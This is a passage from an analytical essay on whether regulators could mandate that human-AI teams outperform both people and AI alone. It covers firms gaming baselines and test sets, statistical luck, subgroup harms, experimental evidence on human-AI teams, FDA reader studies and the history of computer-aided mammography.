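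The regulator could instead fix the baseline as a number, but a firm might inflate that number. New England's grid operator paid factories for using less power than their baseline. Staff at FERC, the US energy regulator, alleged that Rumford Paper, which runs a mill in Maine, cut its own power generation while the operator was measuring its baseline, which made its normal demand on the grid look higher than it was (FERC, 2020). They alleged that Rumford then offered reductions every day at the minimum price, which froze the inflated baseline.

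Freezing a baseline helps only if it was accurate when it was set. Enforcement staff at FERC concluded that consumers paid about $3.3 million in 2007 and 2008 for reductions that never occurred. According to Akin Gump's *FERC orders civil penalties and disgorgement for manipulation*, Rumford settled for a $10 million penalty and gave up about $2.8 million in profits, without admitting or denying the allegations.

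A benchmark from outside the firm is harder to inflate. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) studied factories that earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas left over from making a refrigerant. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that a later study by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a sharp rise in waste gases at two Russian plants after crediting began. Schneider's 2011 paper proposed using an ambitious emissions benchmark as the baseline, so that a factory couldn't earn more by producing more waste.

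By analogy, both cases suggest that firms may inflate a baseline they control when money depends on it. But the firms in those cases earned more for showing a larger gap, while a complementarity test is pass or fail. An outside benchmark for doctors would also go out of date as programs improve and as doctors gain skill or lose it by relying on the software. Someone would have to keep revising it, and firms would lobby over every revision.

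### Choosing the cases

Suppose 400 of system B's 1,000 patients have a detailed medical history that only the doctor can read.

| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed history (400) | 80 errors | 30 | 22 |
| No detailed history (600) | 120 errors | 10 | 28 |
| All patients | 200 errors | 40 | 50 |

If the firm runs the test only on patients with a detailed history, B passes by eight errors. The firm could then use the program for everyone without changing any decisions.

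The obvious fix is for the regulator to draw an independent test set at random from the patients the clinic sees. System B would then fail, as it does in the full test.

Without cheating, the firm could ask for approval only for patients with a detailed history. It would get that approval, but the other 600 patients would go back to the doctor alone, who makes 120 errors on them, compared with the team's 28. Errors across the clinic would rise from 50 to 142.

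Independent test sets also become less reliable with reuse. If a firm can retake the test on the same scans, it can tune its program to them and coach its doctors on them. The regulator therefore needs new scans for each test, and experts to establish the right answers.

### Passing by luck

Suppose there are 60 cases on which either the team or the AI is right but not both, and that neither is really better, so each is equally likely to be right on any of the 60. Assume also that the human alone is clearly worse, so only the AI matters as a baseline. The team passes if it is right on at least 31 of these cases. The chance of an exact tie is about 10%, and the rest splits evenly between passing and failing:

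chance of passing = (1 − 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.45

If the firm can make three independent attempts and submit the best one, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%.

Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in it, even if nobody is trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional form of the law. The teams that pass the test will therefore tend to have been lucky, and their measured gains will on average overstate their real ones.

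Requiring a margin would help. If the team had to make at least 20 fewer errors than the AI, as the clinic's complete rule required, it would have to be right on at least 40 of the 60 cases. An evenly matched team would do that less than 1% of the time in one attempt and about 2% of the time in three. But the margin would also often fail teams with a real but modest advantage. A team that is right in 60% of these cases makes 12 fewer errors than the AI on average, yet it would pass only about 18% of the time.

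A larger test helps only if it also requires a minimum margin. Without one, an evenly matched team's chance of passing rises to about 48% with 10,000 cases, 600 of them like the 60 above, because exact ties become rarer. If the team must make at least 100 fewer errors in the 10,000 cases, an evenly matched team almost never passes, while a team that is right in 60% of the 600 cases passes about four times in five. But at the clinic's reading speeds, testing 10,000 scans with and without the program would take 1,700 hours.

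The regulator could also limit each firm to one attempt a year, which would stop a firm from retaking the test until it passed by luck. But if 20 hospitals each entered one evenly matched team, about nine would still pass under the bare formula.

### Better for most patients and worse for some

As the clinic's group B showed, a team that passes can still do worse on some patients. This can happen even when the doctor and the program are each equally accurate for both groups:

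| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 cases) | 135 errors | 108 | 81 |
| Minority (100 cases) | 15 errors | 12 | 20 |
| All cases | 150 errors | 120 | 101 |

The team passes the test by 19 errors, but its error rate for the minority is 20%, compared with 15% for the doctor alone and 12% for the program alone. An auditor who checked the doctor and the program separately would find no disparity, because the disparity arises only when they work together.

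This could happen if the doctor trusted the algorithm at the wrong times. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor mostly overrides the algorithm where it is more accurate than the doctor and follows it where it is less accurate. The doctor alone has an average error of 0.75 and the algorithm alone 0.5, but together they have an average error of 0.79. Doctors who rarely see minority patients might be worse at telling when the algorithm is wrong about them.

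Donahue and colleagues also prove that a team can't have both complementarity and what they call "fairness of benefit", which means that the team does better than the human alone on every kind of case. In their model, the team never has a lower error rate than its better member on any one kind of case. So if the team beats the human on every kind, the AI must do at least as well as the team on every kind, and the team can't beat the AI overall.

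The paper's introduction says that at least one group must do worse with the team than with the human alone, but the proof supports only a weaker claim. A team that always took the better member's answer would match the human alone where the human is better and outperform the human everywhere else. The groups in the result are also kinds of case, such as blurry scans, which may or may not line up with race, sex or income.

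Complementarity is easier to achieve when each team member's errors are very uneven across kinds of case. In the paper's examples, making the errors more uneven cuts the team's average error from 0.53 to 0.45 and turns a fail into a pass, with each member's average error and the doctor's habits unchanged. The team does improve, but a mandate would therefore favour programs that are excellent on some patients and poor on others.

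Testing each group separately would expose the harm in the table if the test included enough minority cases. The regulator could draw 1,000 of them instead of 100, then weight the results by each group's share of patients. The rule could require the team to do no worse than the human alone in each group, or to do strictly better. In Donahue and colleagues' model, a team that is complementary overall can do no worse on every kind of case, but it can't do strictly better on every kind. A real demographic group mixes many kinds of case, so the stricter requirement might sometimes be achievable there. Under either requirement, the test would protect only the groups it lists.

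Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several imperfect measures could make a target more robust. Averaging the measures would reduce noise, but requiring a team to pass every one would fail more good teams by bad luck, as happens when teams are tested on many patient groups. A team with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time.

### Moving the work onto staff

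If its doctors spent twice as long on each scan, System B's team might cut its errors from 50 to 38 and pass. If they did this only during the test, the result would be a poor guide to how they perform on ordinary working days. If they kept it up, the extra time would have to come from other work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this matters even if the extra accuracy is real. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would put more effort into the basic skills on the test, and critics feared they would put less into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test doesn't measure.

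In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. Whether the employer should reward the measured task depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the worker's cost of effort rises, and their ratio is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour on the measured task crowds out. Suppose an extra hour of reading scans is worth $200 and crowds out half an hour of talking to patients, which is worth $400 an hour. The net gain is 200 − 400 × 0.5 = 0, so the best reward for reading more scans is zero, and in other cases it can be negative.

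Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a flat wage is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The proof relies on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

The conclusion reverses when the two tasks help each other. If checking the program carefully also made doctors better at explaining their findings to patients, C₁₂ would be negative and the employer should reward the measured task more. The model doesn't show which is true of radiology. A mandate also differs from a wage because a clinic gains nothing from accuracy beyond the pass mark, so the pressure on staff would be strongest in clinics just below it. A waiting-time target for English emergency departments offers some evidence of how hospitals respond to such pressure.

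The rule could require clinics to run the test during ordinary shifts, with the usual time for each scan, or it could subtract the cost of staff time from the measured gain, as Ferrario and colleagues do. Either approach would address the doubled reading time, but not losses that timesheets don't record, such as the help a radiologist stops giving to trainees.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to divide the jobs, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A clinic could have some radiologists only read scans with the program while their colleagues see the patients. But the radiologists reading scans would lose what they learn from talking to patients, which is one of the main sources of complementarity.

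## What experiments show about reaching the target

Suppose a firm uses none of these tricks and sincerely wants a human-AI team that outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. It tests its best program with practised users in ordinary working conditions. Experiments suggest it would still struggle, especially when people choose among fixed options and the AI is already more accurate than they are.

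### The average team falls short

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

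The average human-AI team scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, which puts it ahead of about 74% of unaided people if scores follow a bell curve. It scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone, a small but statistically significant loss. Teams can easily beat people alone when the AI is more accurate because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people can improve simply by always following its advice.

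The results varied enormously, and the kind of task and the stronger partner both made a difference:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, a mandate for hospitals, courts and employers would mostly cover decisions, where the average result was a loss.

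One set of experiments in the analysis shows how much it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. Participants from the same pool used an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When they identified birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

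Having the program explain its answers or display its confidence, two fixes that firms might try, made no significant difference across the 106 experiments.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Again, the average team did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments). Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether a team would satisfy a mandate, even if it did better than people alone.

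Teams did better in this second analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The studies also differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this result as a lead for future experiments. Few experiments have tested this way of dividing a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three assigned the parts in advance.

### What a four-item lead would certify

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to produce complementarity. They assembled 1,886 test items on general knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. At least three people recruited online also answered each item. The researchers then used a routing rule, based on how confident each side was, to choose between the AI's answer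 and the people's majority answer.

The researchers dropped 300 items on which the AI was almost always right. They tuned the rules on 40% of the rest and tested them on the other 952 items. The people scored 49.9%, the AI 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%.

That result passes under the bare formula. It amounts to 660 right answers instead of 656. Three of the extra four came from fact-finding questions and one from graduate-level science. On the three sets of items about deception, the combination scored exactly the same as the AI alone.

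Xu and colleagues estimate that their test had a 5.4% chance of detecting a real gain this small. At the usual statistical threshold, a test has a 5% chance of a positive result even when there is no gain, so a real gain this small would barely raise the chance of a positive result.

The researchers tried nine combinations, pairing three ways of collecting the human answers with three routing rules. All nine scored between 69.0% and 69.3% and would have passed, one of them by a single item. The AI supplied between 93% and 99% of the answers each time, so these were hardly nine separate successes, and a pass would show almost nothing about human judgment. Passing would also take a lot of human effort, since the researchers collected 2,856 human answers to the test items and gained four correct ones. A rule that consulted people only when the AI was unsure would need far fewer answers, but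 few institutions would call even that gain efficient in Ferrario and colleagues' sense.

The potential gain was also small, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items. Even perfect routing between them would have raised accuracy by no more than that over the AI alone.

The second result that narrowly met the target came from the 122 items on which the AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Three people answered each item, so the lead was two responses out of 366.

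About two thirds of the improvement came from items the AI had got right, where people adopted its answer. On items the AI had got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. People outscored the AI mostly by agreeing with it more often, although they were included to catch its mistakes.

One method used a program to break each question into smaller parts and ask people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. It worked well for some tasks and very badly for others. When people had to decide whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation, the program split up the surface topic, such as gardening advice, and never asked about the deception.

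### Right answers that the rules couldn't pick out

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found much more room for improvement. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The majority answer of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority answer was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to take would have scored 78.0%.

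Practical routing rules captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, varying the items, the model, the kind of help people received and how confidence was measured. For each configuration, they chose the rule that performed best on the test items, which makes the rules look better than they are. The results still averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever was better, the people or the model.

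Assistance made people worse at what the team needed from them, which was answering correctly when the model was wrong. In one form of assistance, people saw three candidate answers from the model, in random order and with reasons. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, and rose by 7.3 points where it was right.

That is roughly 220 fewer correct answers on items the model got wrong and 190 more on items it got right. People's overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. But the share of items on which a person could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The correct answer was often on the screen, yet in one set of items about lying, when the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of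 the time.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. For example, assisted people recognised 81.2% of the dangerous robot plans, compared with 89.7% for unassisted people, but only 11 people supplied the unassisted answers for that set of 640 items.

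The study also shows how ordinary data handling can change which group looks better. In an early version of the data, one set of items had about seven unassisted answers per question but only about three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted people looked stronger than they were, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another set, the software silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, against 0.08% of the answers under one kind of assistance. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both problems, but a firm acting in good faith might not, and either problem could move a result across a pass mark.

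Rishub Jain led both this project and that of Xu and colleagues, and the two projects share methods, so they are not fully independent evidence. Shi and colleagues still call complementarity a feasible and important target for AI safety and want engineers to pursue it explicitly. Their position, like Ferrario and colleagues' advice to designers, is compatible with opposing a legal mandate.

### When a team can win

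Shi and colleagues give a formula for the most that a team choosing between two answers can gain over its better member:

largest gain = min(Ω, R)

Ω (omega) is the share of cases on which only the human is right, and R is the share on which only the AI is right. In the clinic from the first example, Ω is the smaller share and comes from the 60 scans that only the doctor gets right. If the human and the AI made exactly the same mistakes, both shares would be zero and no rule could help.

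People and machines tend to make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and gave the same images to five image-recognition programs. The correlation in confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs, where 1 would mean that their confidence rose and fell together perfectly.

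Making different mistakes isn't enough for a team to beat its better member if that member is far more accurate. In Shi and colleagues' data, the model was right on 55% of the items that only one side got right, so a rule for choosing between the two had to be right on more than 55% of those items to beat the model. In Xu and colleagues' data, where the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people, that threshold was about 75%. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a person and a program had to be fairly close in accuracy for the combination to win. But their combination had to beat two people or two programs, so the gap they found tolerable doesn't apply directly to a mandate that compares the team with one person and one program.

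Even when its two members are equally accurate, a team faces a small handicap in a legal test, because the better of two noisy scores usually overstates that member's true accuracy. If a doctor and a program both truly average 100 errors in 1,000 scans, and their errors are independent, the lower of their two counts in a single test will average about 95. The team then has to beat that lower count, which neither member would reliably achieve again.

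The hardest condition to meet is knowing whether to believe the human or the AI, though their confidence helps. On the most distorted photographs, Steyvers and colleagues raised the human-AI combination's accuracy from 63.6% to 74.8% by using both sides' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse. In Shi and colleagues' study, however, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time.

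Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that good confidence ratings alone can't guarantee a human-AI team's success. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions, which a fixed rule answers by combining the two team members' probabilities. It assumes that each member is calibrated, so that when a doctor gives many scans an 80% chance of showing a tumour, 80% of them do. Unless the rule practically always follows the same member, in some situations it does worse than the less accurate of the two.

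An invented example shows how the natural rule, following whoever is more confident, can fail. Here the doctor and the program always agree when they are equally sure:

| | Scans | Doctor right | Program right | More confident one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% sure | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Both 60% sure | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Doctor 80% sure, program 60% | 200 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
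| Program 80% sure, doctor 60% | 200 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 650 |

Each member is perfectly calibrated. The doctor is 80% sure on 500 scans and right on 400 of them, and 60% sure on the other 500 and right on 300. The same holds for the program. Yet the rule gets 50 fewer scans right than either would alone, because each member's confidence is misleading exactly when the other is less confident. If the clinic had records of how both performed on the same scans, it would see this and follow the less confident one, get 750 scans right and pass easily.

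Peng and colleagues allow one exception. A calibrated member who is completely certain is never wrong, so the other can safely defer, though 95% certainty isn't enough to guarantee this. One member could therefore make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

Otherwise, the team needs either data on how the doctor and the program performed on the same cases or errors that are independent, and nobody can ensure that a doctor's and a program's errors are independent. A particular clinic could still achieve complementarity, but the theorem means that a regulator can't approve a procedure for combining answers just because the doctor and the program each accurately estimate their own reliability.

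Lessons about when to trust people or AI may also transfer poorly between tasks. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written guidance based on Xu and colleagues' findings about where people outperform AI, then had it assign each of their own items to people or the AI. Across the eight sets of items, this method scored an average of 1.1 points below the AI alone, though the difference could be due to chance. On the items about lying, it beat the AI by 4.6 points, but people alone beat it by seven points.

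### Where teams have succeeded

Complementarity does occur, and several of the successes involve medicine or fact-checking. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues (2025), people scored 80.6%, the AI 87.7% and a combination of the two 89.3%. People relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw the search results and evidence it had found but not its verdict.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI models were significantly more accurate than professionals or AI systems alone, because their different errors cancelled out. Groups with several people and several models did best. This is strong evidence that professionals can add something to AI, but the answers were pooled, so a hospital would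 need more than one doctor using one program to get the same benefit.

A smaller test with medical experts fits the finding that teams do well when the person is the stronger partner. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts outperformed the AI on four tasks across 200 cases. With the AI's help, they became better at recognising uncertain diagnoses, explaining that uncertainty and explaining the diagnoses themselves, but their diagnoses did not become substantially more accurate. The same team could therefore pass or fail a mandate depending on which task the regulator scored.

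In medical imaging, some developers build deferral systems, which decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to a doctor without showing an answer, so the doctor can judge them uninfluenced by the program. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained one to pass on patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. When it looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, it matched an older deferral method on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, while sending 36% of patients to a doctor instead of 69%.

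A later system stages liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the program was better at recognising early scarring, a difference that a human-AI team can use. According to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, the combined system cut the number of radiologist assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0% while performing about as well as an established non-invasive test.

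Those figures measure saved work and don't show whether the system would satisfy a mandate. Deferral also creates a problem for a legislature that wants to keep doctors involved, because a firm acting in good faith might find that the best way to achieve complementarity is to remove the doctor from three quarters of the decisions. A rule that defined the team as a person who makes each decision with the AI's help would exclude that design.

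### From paid volunteers to professionals

Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Xu and colleagues warn that the results could be very different with experts, especially on the graduate-level science questions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people from such crowd-work sites gained less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

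The usual experimental design may also understate what professionals contribute. In most of these tests, the person and the AI see the same question and text, so the person lacks the extra information that Hemmer and colleagues count as a source of complementarity. Professionals also use a program for months and may learn where it tends to fail.

Other features of real work have the opposite effect. Clinicians can have a waiting room full of patients and can lose skills over years of relying on software, while volunteers in a one-hour session experience neither. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Clinical trials of AI in screening, in which radiologists read real patients' scans, provide better evidence on some of these questions than any online test can.

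The laboratory evidence is a poor basis for predicting how many hospitals would pass. It is better evidence that a sensible-looking design can fail, because the participants had clear questions with checkable answers and the researchers were trying to make the teams work.

### Stronger models

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. They rejected sets of items most often because AI already did too well. On one test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for instance, the model scored 95.8%. A regulator couldn't discard a task for that reason, because it would have to test the work that the clinic or court does.

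Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If people corrected 36.7% of them, as the unaided people in Shi and colleagues' study did, and never overrode a right answer, the team would make about 18 fewer errors than the program alone, still short of the clinic's required margin of 20. At the assisted rate of 20.6%, the team would make at most about 10 fewer. The rates for a stronger model might be lower if only the hard cases remain, or higher if it makes unusual mistakes that people notice easily.

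Better models might also be more helpful to the people working with them. They could find evidence that lets a person check an answer, or design a test that exposes a mistake, which Shi and colleagues recommend for overseeing systems that surpass their users. But this would help the team only with errors the model still makes when it works alone. If the model can run the same checks by itself, the baseline improves too. Firms would have the best chance of passing if their staff know something the model can't find out, such as what a patient says when the doctor asks one more question.

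## Medical imaging: devices judged by how clinicians perform with them

Before a company can sell certain programs that flag suspicious spots on medical scans in the US, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that doctors read images better with the program than without it. This is the closest existing practice to a complementarity mandate, but doctors using the program only have to outperform doctors alone, not the program alone.

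### How a reader study works

The requirement covers programs that mark possible cancers on mammograms and breast ultrasound images, nodules on lung X-rays and decay on dental X-rays. Federal regulations require test results showing that the device "improves reader performance" when clinicians use it as instructed. Companies usually produce these results with a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the device. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains how to run one, but its advice isn't binding and companies may propose another method.

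A typical study uses old images for which biopsies or later examinations have established the right answers. Several doctors read every image both with and without the program. If the program will show its marks from the start of a reading, each doctor reads half the images unaided and half with the program, waits at least four weeks to forget them, and then swaps the halves.

If doctors will use the program as a second look, the study can be quicker. The doctor records an opinion, then immediately sees the program's marks and revises the opinion. But reading this way means spending longer on each image, and the extra time alone may improve the answer. A doctor who knows that help is coming may also flag too little on the first reading, which makes the program look more useful than it is. To discourage this, the FDA suggests that the company stop after the first reading on a random share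 of the images, and tell the doctor which ones only after that reading.

The two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the doctor flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the doctor clears. Doctors can raise sensitivity just by flagging more patients, but this lowers specificity. The FDA therefore recommends a main measure that accounts for this trade-off. Doctors rate how suspicious each image looks, for example from 0 to 100, and analysts plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under that curve is the chance that a random diseased patient's image gets a higher rating than a random healthy patient's. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A doctor who merely starts flagging more patients moves along the curve without increasing the area under it.

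The advice also covers several ways a weak test can make a company's device look better than it is. The company should choose its measures and success criteria before the test starts, and shouldn't pick images based on how well the device handles them. If it reuses test images, it should limit how often, keep the results for individual images away from its developers and recruit new readers. The regulations require enough images from important patient groups to estimate the device's performance in each, but the company doesn't have to prove an improvement in every group.

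### Why a pass shows augmentation only

A company that updates its own detection software doesn't always need a new reader study. In a companion document on applications for such software, the FDA accepts that running the old and new versions on the same images may be enough if the new version finds more abnormalities without adding false marks, or makes fewer false marks without missing more abnormalities. The new marks also have to fall in roughly the same places as the old ones, because two programs with equal scores can draw a doctor's attention to different things. Otherwise the agency generally expects the test to include doctors, since it regards the reader as "an integral part of the diagnostic process".

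The FDA recommends that every application include results for the program alone, but doctors using the program don't have to beat those results. A reader study therefore tests for human augmentation. The clinic's team with 110 errors would pass it despite failing a complementarity test.

A regulator couldn't turn this evaluation into a complementarity test just by comparing two results already in the file. The program is scored on its marks, such as the share of tumours it marks and the number of false marks per image, while the doctor is scored on a decision, such as whether to call the patient back. To score the program on that decision, someone would have to invent a rule, such as calling back every patient with at least one mark. A program designed to mark anything doubtful would score very badly under that rule, and the doctor and program together would easily outperform the program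 alone.

Because the FDA's baseline excludes the program working alone, a vendor can make the test easier to pass by improving its program. Under a complementarity mandate, the same improvement could prevent approval. The disadvantage of the FDA's approach is that a device can pass even if clinicians using it are much less accurate than the program alone.

Ferrario and colleagues' complaint about relative scores applies here too, since cutting errors from 400 in 1,000 to 380 counts as an improvement even though many errors remain. But besides the reader study, the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as a comparable one already on the market. So the FDA's practice resembles the mixed rule that their paper doesn't discuss, which combines a relative team test with other duties.

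### The human-AI team principle

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for developing medical AI. One was to focus on the performance of the human-AI team. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, adopted a final international version of the principles in January 2025.

IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) recommends that manufacturers assess a device in the setting where people will use it, not just in isolation. They should consider users' skills, how well users understand the device's output and its limits, whether users might rely on it too much, and foreseeable mistakes or misuse. Other principles recommend testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. None of them sets a baseline or a minimum score,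 so a manufacturer could follow them all and still report that clinicians using its device do worse than the device alone.

The April 2026 draft of IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists further risks that arise when people work with AI programs, including automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), fatigue from constant checking, and the loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance. According to the draft, such risks may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. This seriously limits any one-off test, because a reader study occupies a doctor for a few sessions, while the hospital may use the program for years.

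For programs that support a human decision, the draft suggests study designs that explicitly measure how the human and the program perform together. Options for clinical evaluation range from old images and simulations to live studies. One option is a "silent" trial, in which the program runs on current patients but the doctors don't see its output. Without changing anyone's care, a silent trial can measure the doctor's errors and the program's errors on the same patients, which are two of the three numbers in the complementarity formula.

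After release, manufacturers would track how the device performs in its workflow, by patient group and hospital where feasible. They would decide in advance which results should trigger an investigation. For example, if doctors started overriding a program often even though its own accuracy hadn't changed, the manufacturer might look into why. Whether the measured performance is good enough would depend on how serious the disease is, whether a later step would catch an error, and whether the program can start treatment without review.

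This approach fits what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, but the draft is not itself a regulation. The IMDRF offers it as a set of shared considerations that each country can adopt or ignore.

### Computer-aided mammography

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the program's marks and reconsider. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payments for mammograms read this way, and use spread rapidly. By 2015 radiologists were using the programs for most US screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

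Two large studies examined computer-aided detection in practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

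| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, before adoption | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Fenton, after adoption | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman, without software | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman, with software | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

In Fenton and colleagues' study, specificity fell by more than chance could explain, which meant 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure. Some of their radiologists had read mammograms both with and without the software, and their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, although the margin of error was wide.

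### Why practice fell short

Part of the explanation is that cancer is rare in screening. The FDA allows companies to use a higher share of diseased cases in a reader study, because a realistic sample would need an enormous number of images. Suppose a study has 100 mammograms with cancer and 100 without. With the software, doctors find 82 cancers instead of 75 and raise 12 false alarms instead of 10. Finding seven more cancers seems well worth two more false alarms. But among 1,000 women in ordinary screening, perhaps five have cancer. At the same rates, doctors using the software would find about 0.35 more cancers and raise about 20 more false alarms, or nearly 60 for each additional cancer found.

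This would make a good test result look disappointing in practice even if doctors behaved the same way in the test and in practice. It fits Fenton and colleagues' results fairly well, but it can't explain why sensitivity did not rise in the later, larger study.

Doctors probably don't behave the same way in a study as they do in the clinic. The FDA warns that readers may change their habits when they notice that a test set is full of disease, or because they know that no patient's care depends on their answer. In a clinic, a program that puts an average of one false mark on each examination makes radiologists dismiss about 1,000 marks for every five cancers, most of which they would have found anyway. After that many false marks, they probably give each new one less attention than a study volunteer who has seen only a few.

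Doctors may also come to trust the absence of a mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. In another experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Even the very experienced readers gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. Both experiments used far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to practice. But a drop in performance does fit Lehman and colleagues' finding about radiologists who worked both with and without computer assistance.

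Neither of the two studies of practice assigned the software at random, so the patients or clinics compared may have differed. Fenton and colleagues observed their seven facilities soon after adoption, when radiologists were still learning to use the software. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the later study's results, because that study covers years when the technology was already widespread.

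The programs of that period were also much less capable than current ones, which may matter most. Distraction or misplaced trust can easily cancel out a small benefit. Medicare's extra payment didn't depend on results, so clinics had little financial reason to find out whether the programs helped.

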